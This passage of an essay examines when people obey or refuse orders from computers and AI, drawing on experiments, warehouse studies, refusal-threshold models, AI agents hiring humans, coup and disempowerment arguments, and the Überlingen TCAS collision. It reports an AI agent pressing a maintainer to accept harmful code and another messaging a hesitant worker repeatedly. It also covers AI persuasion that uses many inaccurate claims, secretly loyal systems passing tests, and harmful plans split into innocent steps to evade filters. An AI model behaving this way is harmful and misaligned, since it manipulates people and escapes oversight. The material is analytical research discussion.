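On average, people moved 31% of the way for the human supervisor and 24% of the way for the AI. Someone who first proposed a cut of $1,000 would have ended up at about $1,980 for Alex Davie and $1,760 for CompNet. The gap was larger in the fourth experiment, where participants believed they were setting a real person's bonus and moved 40% of the way for the human and 29% for the AI.

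The researchers suggested that people obey an AI supervisor less because they see less of a mind in it, meaning less ability to plan, think things through and feel. Their other two experiments give this mixed support. A human supervisor described as short on empathy and foresight got no more obedience than the AI did (26% and 27%), while a thoughtful and compassionate one got 42%. But when the researchers gave the AI a human name, a human voice and supposed emotions, people rated its mind higher than a mechanical one's yet obeyed it no more.

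In an exploratory result that bears on the argument over Milgram, the tendency to obey the human more than the AI was especially strong among people who generally obey their bosses without question. They seem to have had a habit of obeying people in particular, because a reflex that any authority could trigger should have made them defer to the AI just as readily. However, the evidence comes from paid online volunteers playing a role, and an imaginary promotion is a weak incentive.

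### A rule from ChatGPT

There is less evidence about language models as bosses. *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, but it is about following a rule rather than a manager. In the experiment, 977 Americans each saw 20 coins on a screen, which disappeared one per second. They could press a button at any time to keep the remaining coins, worth 10 cents each. The rule was to wait until a sign changed from minus to plus, which took 12 seconds, so following it cost them $1.20.

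Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Even so, 64.3% of participants who had read that ChatGPT chose the rule followed it, compared with 63.9% of those who had read that another participant chose it. With nearly 500 people in each group, a large difference would have shown up.

Most people obeyed even though *K* was zero and obedience cost money, so the refusal rule leaves something out. Suri and colleagues think that some people respect rules for their own sake, and that others follow them because they expect most people to do so or to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. One could treat these motives as a penalty that people impose on themselves. If so, a hospital that promises never to punish a refusal has removed only part of *K*.

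People obeyed the AI as much as they obeyed a person here, but less in the pay-cut experiments. One possible reason is that the coin rule was harmless, whereas the pay cut was unfair to somebody else, and people may object to a machine's involvement mainly when a moral question arises. Another is that the human who set the coin rule was a stranger with no rank, so ChatGPT was being compared with a much weaker authority than a senior colleague. Participants who felt closer to the rule setter, whether human or AI, were more inclined to comply when they expected others to, which fits the second explanation.

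### The employer behind the machine

Refusing a human boss usually means disappointing someone the subordinate will see again, and perhaps having to explain the refusal in person. A program does not take offence. People may also doubt that it has understood the circumstances, particularly when an order would hurt someone. For both reasons, they may be a little less likely to obey a program than a person giving the same order.

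But a program's authority comes from the employer, who can punish workers for disobeying the program as easily as for disobeying a foreman. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) similarly describes an AI supervisor's stake in a worker's output as only instrumental, a reflection of the employer's stake. Luna's staff could ignore Luna, but Andon Labs, as their employer, could punish them for it.

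Employers may not need threats to get people to follow ethically doubtful instructions. *Feeling Obliged to Follow* reports an experiment with 615 full-time employees in which researchers prompted some to think about work and others to think about private life. All of them then received an instruction to follow a rule that was good for the organisation but ethically doubtful. Thinking about work made people more likely to comply if they readily accepted differences in power. Their real employers weren't involved, so being reminded that they were subordinates seems to have been enough.

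Some workers may even prefer an algorithm. UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment in a retail warehouse, in which productivity rose by an average of 17.9% when workers believed an algorithm had set their workload. One possible reason is that a foreman might give his friends the easy jobs, and favouritism seems less likely with an algorithm. That is a sensible reason to accept a workload, but it could also make people slower to question an order, even though an impartial algorithm can still be wrong.

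This suggests that an employer who replaces a human manager with a program loses some obedience but probably keeps most of it. How much is lost depends on the work. Nobody has yet run an experiment in which real employees receive wrong orders from a language model that has authority over their jobs.

### Packers who choose a bigger box

In ordinary work, people do depart from a computer's orders when they have a practical reason and little to fear. In warehouses owned by the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box and in what sequence. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* that packers deviated from these instructions for 5.8% of packages.

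That is at least five times the rate at which Polish clerks changed a profile, but the comparison is loose. A packer finds out within seconds that the last item won't fit, while a clerk might never learn whether a different profile would have helped somebody find a job.

Packers sometimes deviated because they had information that the algorithm lacked, and so had a better solution. In other cases they could not, or would not, follow the prescription exactly. The algorithm is designed to waste as little space as possible, which can produce arrangements that are quicker to abandon than to work out. On the whole, the deviations made packing slower.

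The researchers predicted which packages people would move to a larger box and adjusted the algorithm's instructions for those packages, rather than trying to make the packers more obedient. Alibaba then assigned orders at random to the old algorithm or the new one. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (2021) reports that, for the targeted packages, the new version cut the rate of switching to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and the average packing time by 4.5%. The company could do this only because it had recorded what packers did when they departed from the algorithm's instructions. If it had punished every deviation, packers would have struggled on with the smaller boxes, and the problem would not have shown up in the data.

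Amazon warehouse managers have been bypassing software that directs staffing, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*. Some said the software reacted to a brief drop in packages by recommending staff cuts that made no sense on the floor, or that it pulled workers away from urgent areas. Amazon appears to have chosen enforcement, which a planning document called "our highest-leverage mechanism".

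This is a newsletter's summary, and the managers had their own reasons to dislike losing control. Enforcement might well improve things if they were mostly defending their habits. But if they knew about conditions on the floor that the software had no data on, enforcement raises *K* for the people whose refusals are most useful. Amazon could find out which is true by comparing the results when managers followed the software with the results when they bypassed it.

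### Arguing the subordinate round

Most of the systems described so far only issue instructions. A language model can also reply to objections. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 25% chance that a dose is wrong. With no penalty for refusing, her threshold for refusal is 17%, so she refuses. If the system then gives her several plausible reasons for the dose and her estimate falls to 15%, she will give the injection, even though nobody has threatened her and she is as free to refuse as she was before.

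In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how good current models are at changing people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with participants who chatted about a neutral subject. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations in total.

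One group of human persuaders consisted of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems did. Professional canvassers did worse than the debaters. Of the 275 people the researchers assessed individually in the first two experiments, none had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Further coaching, with a tool that showed the debaters what the AI would have said in their place, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

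The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower version made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and the normal one made 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted very well how far opinions moved.

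Accuracy mattered much less. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had heard was false. A nurse facing 37 claims about a dose could not check them all anyway. At a minute each, that would take more than half an hour, and conversations in the experiments typically lasted 14 minutes.

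The AI could also get people to act. In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while a conversation with the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no lasting effect on donations. This fading is a considerable limitation for influencing an election, but it hardly matters when a system needs someone to act immediately, because the nurse will have given the injection long before the effect wears off.

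But these numbers don't measure how often an AI could talk nurses into giving wrong doses. A 13-point shift in a stranger's view of a policy is not equivalent to a 13-percentage-point change in a professional's estimate of the probability that an order is wrong. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also slightly smaller among people who knew more about an issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among the less informed). Giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than doing something that might kill a patient. And a nurse can look at the patient, which may provide better evidence than anything on the screen.

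The same ability is useful when the order is right. Most of the nurse's doubts are about correct doses, and a system that could talk her out of them would keep her from refusing many correct orders. But it might talk her out of justified doubts just as effectively. If she can't tell its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones, feeling more confident after the conversation is little evidence that her doubt was mistaken.

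Some warnings may help more than others. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive in earlier research. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce its effect. More than 95% of that chatbot's claims passed the researchers' test of accuracy, so the warning made people resist a case that was largely true. A similar warning might lead a subordinate to make more false refusals as well as more justified ones. It is also unclear whether the warning would make her any more sceptical, since she already knows that the commanding system is there to get things done.

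## Refusal when the work is spread over many people

One nurse can stop an injection by refusing to give it. A bigger order, such as closing a hospital or arresting thousands of people, takes many people to carry out, and each additional person might refuse. But whoever gives the order can look for someone else to do the job.

### The power of the governed

Rulers depend on people who could physically disobey them, and political writers noticed this centuries before there were computers. La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (about 1548) argued that a tyrant's power comes from the people, who could free themselves without violence if they stopped serving him. Two centuries later, Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that "Force is always on the side of the governed", so rulers have only opinion to support them. He thought this was true even of military despots. A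 Roman emperor might force his unarmed subjects to act against their will, but he had to win over the guards he used to do it.

The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of protest on the same idea in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He traced a ruler's power to sources such as authority, skilled people, material resources and the ability to punish, all of which depend on cooperation. According to the *Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace* (2010), Sharp thought that people obey for reasons that include habit, self-interest and fear of sanctions. They can weaken the ruler's power by withdrawing their consent.

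A commanding computer fits this theory better than most rulers do. An emperor could use some force himself, but the hospital's computer needs a nurse to give the injection and a manager to discipline her if she refuses. If managers ignored the computer's reports of refusals, nurses would face no penalty for refusing.

La Boétie thought that people rarely withdraw their consent because so many of them profit from the tyrant. He considered these people, rather than the tyrant's guards, the "secret of domination". Five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand hold posts under the six hundred. Nearly everyone has somebody below him and would lose that position by refusing. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objects that dividing society into rulers and subjects leaves out structures such as bureaucracy. For example, a charge nurse who takes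 orders from the computer and passes others on to her staff is both a subject and a ruler.

People who all want to refuse may also fail to do so because they can't coordinate. Forty nurses might each be willing to refuse an order to give a drug if enough of the others did. If each expects to be alone, all forty give the drug, and each sees the others' compliance as proof that she would have been alone. Hume's "opinion" therefore has to include people's opinions about what everyone else will do.

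### Who refuses first

The penalty for refusing usually falls as more people refuse, because a hospital can dismiss one nurse much more easily than forty. Suppose the penalty *K* is 60 for the first nurse to refuse an order, and 6 less for each colleague who has already refused. As before, preventing the harm has a weight of 100 and a false refusal has a weight of −20. A nurse who is more than 67% sure that the order is wrong will refuse alone. One who puts the chance at 60% will wait until two colleagues have refused, one who puts it at 50% will wait for four, and one who puts it at 30% will wait for eight.

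The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modeled crowds by giving each person a threshold for joining a riot, which is the proportion of the group he would have to see join before he did so himself. People with a threshold of zero are "instigators", who will riot even if nobody else does.

In Granovetter's best-known example, the 100 people in a crowd each have a different threshold, from 0 to 99. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window. This brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until everyone is rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would riot alone. Granovetter pointed out that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens, although the crowds are almost identical.

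The same thing can happen on a ward. In the table, ten nurses receive the same order, and each threshold is the number of colleagues who must refuse before that nurse does. Each of the last three rows is the top row with one nurse's threshold raised by one.

| Thresholds of the ten nurses | How many refuse |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
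| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |

A survey of the nurses' attitudes would hardly distinguish these teams, because the average threshold is 4.5 in the top row and 4.6 in the others. Yet which team was on duty could decide whether everybody refused or nobody did.

Real groups are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in what individuals do makes the group's behaviour less sensitive to such differences, and so more predictable. In the second row of the table, the refusals stop at three because no nurse has a threshold of 3. If the nurse with a threshold of 9 refused for a reason of her own, there would be four refusals, and everyone else would follow. Macy and Evtushenko also studied how collective behaviour can succeed when the group has little interest in the outcome. A ward could refuse a good order in this way, because one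 nurse made a mistake and the others followed her.

Threshold models became a popular explanation of the Arab Spring. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012) discusses their weaknesses in explaining uprisings. One obvious difficulty is that nobody can see a threshold. After a revolt, it is easy to propose thresholds that would have produced it, but equally plausible ones would have produced no revolt. The model is more useful for explaining why refusal is hard to predict than for predicting it.

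It also assumes that people can see what others do. People in a street can see who has thrown a stone, but a commanding system can send each order to a separate screen or headset. Three nurses on three floors might refuse the same instruction without hearing about each other, and each would then face the penalty for refusing alone. A shared list of refused orders would let them find out, but hospital managers might not want one because false refusals could spread through it too.

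### Five posts to fill

When an order needs several people to carry it out, even a fairly low rate of refusal can stop most orders. Suppose an order needs five people, each doing a different job, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. If nobody can be replaced, the order goes ahead only when all five agree. That happens 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the order is blocked 67% of the time.

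Now suppose the organiser can try up to three people for each post. A post stays empty only if all three refuse, which happens 0.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five posts stays empty is about 4%. In general, if there are *n* posts, *m* people available for each, and a chance *q* that a person refuses, the probability that the order is blocked is 1 − (1 − *q*<sup>*m*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>.

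| People available for each post | Chance that the order is blocked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 4% |

Finding replacements takes little effort. If three people are available for each of the five posts and each person refuses 20% of the time, the organiser would ask only about six people on average when trying to fill every post. For refusals to block the order 67% of the time, as they would without replacements, each person would have to refuse 58% of the time.

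Replacement also lets correct orders go ahead when someone wrongly refuses them. If everyone were like the careful nurse from earlier, who refuses 60% of wrong orders and 5% of right ones, the five posts without replacements would block 99% of wrong orders but also 23% of right ones. With three candidates for each post, they would block 70% of wrong orders and fewer than one right order in a thousand. That is a good trade-off in many settings, but it depends on people being much more likely to refuse a wrong order than a right one, and on their judgements being independent.

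### People who refuse together

People in the same organisation seldom make independent decisions. Soldiers who attended the same lesson on unlawful orders tend to refuse the same ones. If a hospital dismissed a nurse last month for refusing an order, everyone on the ward has probably heard about it and become more cautious about refusing. A mistyped blood result will mislead every nurse who reads the record.

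In each row of the next table, the average person still refuses 20% of wrong orders. In the middle row, a quarter of wrong orders contain an obvious mistake, and each person is 80% likely to refuse those. Nobody notices anything wrong with the rest.

| How people's refusals are related | Blocked, one person per post | Blocked, up to three per post |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 4% |
| All can see some mistakes, and none can see the others | 25% | 24% |
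| Everyone refuses or nobody does | 20% | 20% |

When the same things influence everyone, refusal is therefore a weaker check if nobody can be replaced and a stronger one if people can be. Only one of the five people doing different jobs needs to notice the mistake, so they are a better check if they have different information. The three candidates for one job are a better check if the same things make them refuse, because all three have to.

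One way to share it is to tell each candidate about earlier refusals. Suppose again that 2% of orders are wrong and that every nurse is like the careful one. If one nurse has refused an order, the chance that it is wrong rises from 2% to about 20%. If a second nurse, judging independently, has also refused it, the chance is about 75%. A third nurse who knew this would have good reason to refuse. If the computer sends her the order as though it were new, she starts from 2% instead of 75%.

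The estimate of 75% would be too high if the second nurse refused only because the first had. Her refusal would then add no evidence, and the correct figure would still be 20%. It would help to ask the second nurse for her judgement before telling her about the first, and to tell the third about both.

### Dividing a task hides its purpose

The calculations above assume that each person has some chance of recognising a bad order. Dividing the work can remove that chance. During the Second World War, thousands of workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee operated machines that enriched uranium for the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Most of them did not know what they were making, and they did not need to know in order to watch a dial and turn a knob.

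A hospital computer could do something similar by accident. Suppose it prescribes a blood thinner at four times the right dose, but splits the total into four injections on different shifts. Each nurse sees a normal dose. The fourth might notice the error if she checked the chart, but a nurse who saw only her own instruction could not tell it from a correct one, however carefully she read it. Her *d′* for this error, which measures how well she can tell wrong orders from right ones, would be zero. If she refuses 5% of correct orders, she will also refuse 5% of these.

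Dividing the work can also make people less likely to refuse even when they know its purpose. In one of Milgram's later variations, the volunteer did a subsidiary job while somebody else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 people continued to the end. Each person can tell himself that he isn't the one doing the harm.

Somebody has to see the pieces together to catch an error of this kind. In the hospital, this could be a pharmacist who adds up the day's doses. The pharmacist may never give an injection, but needs the authority to stop the remaining ones. If each piece goes to a stranger in a different city, whoever divided the task may be the only one who sees them all.

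### AI agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks and pay people to do them. The founders' Y Combinator profile, *RentAHuman*, describes uses such as taking photographs in shops, collecting data for robotics companies and helping an AI manage a laundromat. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that an agent helping to run a convention detected that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more.

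Such cases show that an agent can get strangers to do physical work, but not how often this happens. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. They found that 99 had come through channels meant for software and the other 204 through web browsers, presumably from people. An account called "Clawdia" posted a request to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at a set time. Another, called "Cursor Agent", posted software tasks, apparently from inside a programming tool.

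A person can use a software channel too, so the 99 listings don't prove that an AI acted alone. But some accounts posted many similar listings within seconds or minutes of one another, which at least suggests automation. (Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job advertisements probably counts places for workers. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places between them, because one listing can seek hundreds of people.)

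*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a larger set of listings from 31 May. Of the 779 that advertised a task, the platforms labelled 676 as coming from a human and 72 as from an agent or bot. Half of those 72 appeared under a single name. Three-quarters of the 72 asked for some action in the physical world, compared with 45% of the listings labelled human. The difference may reflect a few customers who needed a lot of fieldwork.

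These labels are weak evidence of whether a human or an agent posted a task. Someone who posts a task can choose a false label, and in February the site had labelled all 99 of the listings from software channels as human. The share of listings that really came from agents in May could therefore have been well above 9%. YeckehZaare also studied only advertisements, 404 of which were already cancelled, so the figures don't show how many tasks anyone completed. Two rival sites were almost empty.

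There appear to be far more workers than tasks. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's own count of more than 776,000 sign-ups by July, about a thousand for every task in the May sample. Many may have signed up out of curiosity and never returned. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who offered his time for $5 an hour and heard from no agents. When he applied for tasks, an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and an email.

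He could ignore the messages, and an agent on such a site has little power to punish anyone. But it doesn't need to punish him if it can hire someone else. Suppose a job has five parts, with ten people available for each, and a part fails only if all ten refuse. If each person independently refused 20% of the time, refusals would block the job about once in two million attempts. If each refused 60% of the time, they would still block it only about 3% of the time. Real applicants would probably refuse less often than in either case, because people who dislike a task don't apply for it.

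Workers on the site also see only the description of a task, not its purpose. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 of the 303 listings. Human coders had judged all but one of those to be a security concern. The result is encouraging for detecting crude abuse, although the researchers wrote the rules after studying the same listings. Rules applied to one listing at a time will not catch a harmful plan made up of innocent ones, so *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends filters that assess combinations of harmless-looking steps. Even these would fail if the agent spread the steps over several websites.

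A person whom an agent approaches can still block it by refusing. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a July 2026 case in which an agent the institute was testing pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code, and the maintainer refused. The institute warned, however, that the margin had been narrow in several cases.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

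An organisation that expects its staff to refuse can hire other people, or it could replace its staff with machines. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove an old obstacle to seizing power. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, just as Hume's emperor needed the support of his guards. If AI could do all these jobs, a leader could give them to systems loyal only to him, and would no longer need to persuade many people to support a coup.

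Replacing people with obedient machines would make an order less likely to be blocked. As a rough example, if an order needs all five posts to carry it out, and five people each independently refuse 20% of the time with nobody to replace them, they block it 67% of the time. If machines take over three of the posts, the remaining two people block it 36% of the time. One person blocks it 20% of the time, and with machines in all five posts it always goes ahead.

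Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders. Such an AI might be a better safeguard than a frightened young soldier, because it has no career to protect and no family that anyone could threaten. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build in such rules. But they also worry that the people who control an AI project could secretly make its systems loyal to themselves, and that these systems would pass every test and still obey those people later.

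Machines could also fail together. Unlike ten thousand soldiers, who have different upbringings, friends and doubts, ten thousand copies of one model have the same training. If one copy accepts an unlawful order, the others probably will too. The copies are therefore close to the bottom row of the table on shared refusals, where everyone refuses or nobody does. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would restore some of the variety found among soldiers.

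Human refusal, the check that AI would remove, is already unreliable. Coups have succeeded and armies have massacred civilians with human soldiers in every post. But refusal can still matter a great deal, because the risk of it can deter leaders. A general who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that his troops will refuse may never give the order, and no record of refusals would include that case.

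A leader would need people's help to replace people with machines. Engineers must build the machines, legislators must fund them and officers must hand over their duties. Any of them could refuse, which is a good reason to doubt that the change could happen overnight. But it could happen in steps that each look reasonable, such as adopting a drone that keeps a pilot out of danger or a program that clears a backlog of forms. The people who approve these steps are in much the same position as the nurses who each give a quarter of an overdose.

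### Keeping the post and losing the influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone plotting it or any AI turning against them. It argues that governments, businesses and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A state depends on its citizens for taxes, work and soldiers, and a company depends on its employees and customers. If AI supplies more of what these institutions need, they have less reason to respond to people. Elections and consumer choice may continue, but with less effect. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another, for example when companies that profit from AI use their money to influence politics.

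People could keep their jobs and titles throughout this process. The director of a benefits office, for example, might sign every policy change while an AI system writes the options, estimates what each would cost and drafts the replies to critics. After some years, nobody in the office would be able to do this work. The director would still be free to refuse, but she would be choosing among options the system wrote, using estimates she couldn't check, and if she rejected every option she would have nothing to put in its place.

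The theory of obedience is of little help here, because it is about orders that people would want to refuse if they understood them. The director may never receive such an order, since every option she is given could be sensible and better than what her staff used to produce.

Critics can reply that voters could still elect a government that restricted AI, and that owners could still switch their systems off. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would discourage this, since a company or country that kept people in charge of slower decisions might fall behind those that didn't. A system also becomes harder to switch off once it does work that people used to do. After only a few months, Andon Market's employee could not take a payment while Luna was offline.

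AI could also help people resist. The forty nurses failed to refuse together because none of them knew what the others thought, and a program that worked for them could ask each one in confidence and announce the total. AI systems that faithfully served their users might make it easier for citizens to notice that they were losing influence and to act together. Much depends on who controls the systems. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that making each system obey its user would be enough, because users would still face pressure to compete.

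Their argument is hard to test, partly because losing influence can look like sensible delegation. Suppose the director changed 50 of the system's 1,000 recommendations five years ago and changes only 5 of 1,000 today, and every change was justified. If the number of wrong recommendations has fallen from 80 to 8, she still catches the same share of them. If 80 are still wrong, she now misses 75, compared with 30 before.

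## When overriding the computer makes things worse

The director may now be changing fewer of the computer's recommendations because she found that most of her changes did harm. A nurse's refusals can do harm too. When the computer chooses doses much better than she does, patients might be safer if she could not refuse at all.

### Moor's car

Moor, whose 1979 paper separated the ability to decide from the power to decide, also examined three rules for limiting computers and called them all dubious. He rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions people want to make themselves, because a computer might save many lives by making medical decisions that people would rather keep. He also doubted the rule that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently, because some work is so dull or dangerous that giving it to a slightly worse computer could be kinder.

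The remaining rule was that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. Moor thought this rule seemed the most reasonable, especially to anyone who had read science fiction about machines enslaving people. As a counterexample, he supposed that human drivers kill tens of thousands of people, that computers drive cars much more safely, and that the accident rate soars whenever people override the computer. He argued that there would then be good moral and practical reasons to stop people from overriding it.

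If the facts were as Moor supposed, his conclusion would be hard to reject. But accident statistics alone could not establish those facts, because passengers would mostly take over when something already looked wrong. Suppose passengers take over on 1,000 of a million trips, and 10 of those trips end in a crash, as do 10 of the other 999,000. The trips with an override crash about a thousand times as often as the rest. Yet if 20 of them would have crashed without intervention, the passengers prevented 10 crashes. Finding out whether overriding does harm therefore requires an estimate of what would have happened without it.

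Moor's argument also applies only to overrides that cause accidents. Grabbing the wheel at high speed might be disastrous, but pressing a button that tells the car to pull over might be quite safe.

*In Honor of James Moor*, a retrospective on his work, credits the 1979 paper with identifying several issues still central to debates about AI. Johnson's argument that people cannot keep values out of a computer's decisions is a reason to be cautious about the car. Its program has to include a rule for how much extra risk a cyclist should bear to save the passengers a minute. Accident figures can show that the car crashes less often than a human driver, but not that it divides the remaining risk fairly. People who disagree with that division need a way to change it, though not in the middle of a journey.

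### Keeping the power to revoke

Kuflik, in *Computers in control* (1999), agrees that people can reasonably defer to a person or computer with greater expertise. But he thinks they cannot reasonably give up "background-oversight", which means being prepared to review, at least periodically, whether the expert is working as they authorised it to, and to revoke its authority if necessary.

This is compatible with Moor's conclusion, because Moor was writing about single decisions and Kuflik about the whole arrangement. A city could stop passengers from taking the wheel but still review the crash figures every month and keep the power to take the cars off the road. Moor would probably have approved, since he held that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent a computer is and why they are using it instead of a person. He feared that economic pressure would discourage them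 from asking.

The combination works only if the reviewers can find out about mistakes. Overrides are one way to do so, as when Alibaba learned from its packers which boxes were too small. A city that forbids overrides needs another source of information, such as crash recorders and independent investigators.

The reviewers must also be able to do without the system. Kuflik warns that people make themselves more fallible if they rely on computers so heavily that they lose touch with the experience the programs were based on. If nobody in the city could drive any more, revoking the cars' authority would bring traffic to a halt, so the council might tolerate many crashes before doing it.

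Periodic reviews can also come too late. If a faulty update killed three people a day, about 90 could die before a monthly review. For a system that could start a nuclear war, a periodic review would not protect against the first mistake.

### The collision over Überlingen

Airliners carry a computer, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose orders pilots are almost never allowed to override. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS warns the pilots to look out for traffic. If a collision seems likely, it issues a "resolution advisory", such as an instruction to climb, which is an order despite its name. TCAS cannot move the controls itself, so it is a commanding system.

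*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how TCAS chooses an order. The computer projects where the aircraft would be if the pilots climbed and if they descended, assuming they take five seconds to react. It picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, and then the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough room. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

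On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew to Barcelona, and the Boeing had two pilots aboard. According to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the accident, a single controller in Zurich was handling the whole airspace. A late arrival at another airport kept him moving between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning and his telephones. A controller in Karlsruhe could see the danger and called three times but couldn't get through.

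| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 38 | The Tupolev's crew began to descend |
| 36 | TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledged it |
| 22 | TCAS ordered the Boeing to descend faster |
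| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported by radio that they were descending on TCAS orders, while the controller was busy at his other screen |
| 8 | TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them the other aircraft was on their right, when it was coming from their left. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

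The FAA concludes that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They would probably also have missed each other if both crews had ignored it, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev passed about 1,100 feet below. The danger arose because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other overrode it. Each TCAS order was safe only if the other crew didn't do the opposite of its own order, whereas the result of a nurse refusing an order doesn't usually depend on what a nurse on another ward has done with hers.

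The Tupolev's crew had reason to follow the controller rather than TCAS. Their flight manual called the controller's instructions the most important tool for avoiding a collision and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The manual used by DHL, the Boeing's operator, followed American guidance, which told pilots to obey TCAS. German investigators found that each crew had done what its training required. Russian officials objected that the Boeing's pilots were on the same radio frequency and could have heard the controller sending the Tupolev down. That may be true, but they had about half a minute to work out what the instruction meant, and one of them had been in the lavatory when the warnings began.

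A similar collision nearly happened over Japan 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed him although TCAS was ordering them to climb. The other aircraft, a DC-10, was also descending, as its own TCAS had ordered. The 747's pilots dived beneath the DC-10 at the last moment, and nine people on board the 747 were seriously injured. Japanese investigators recommended that pilots always comply with TCAS, but their letter went out a few weeks after the collision over Überlingen.

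### The rule against overriding TCAS

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, changed its rules in March 2003, effective that November. Pilots must now follow the advisory and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation office BAZL, states that pilots must comply immediately even if the advisory contradicts air traffic control. American crews, however, may decline an advisory if they believe that following it would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and stay clear of it.

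The rule makes sense because pilots have only seconds to respond and cannot see what the other crew's computer has ordered. Pilots who follow an unnecessary order may lose a few hundred feet of altitude, while refusing a necessary one could kill everybody on board. TCAS also withholds orders when its data on the other aircraft's path are very uncertain, so pilots are less likely to receive one based on poor data. Katz and colleagues cite earlier modelling in which TCAS cut collision risk by a factor of about eight even when only one aircraft carried it. Some of the remaining risk must come from orders that fail or make matters worse, but a pilot would have only a few seconds to recognise them.

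People have kept control of TCAS in Kuflik's sense without requiring crews in the air to judge whether a particular order is right. Investigators studied the recordings from both accidents, and in 2008 engineers released a new version that can reverse its orders in more situations, including some in which one aircraft is following the other down. They also replaced the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because pilots sometimes did the opposite of what the old wording meant. A successor, ACAS X, can take uncertainty into account and is designed to reduce unnecessary alerts.

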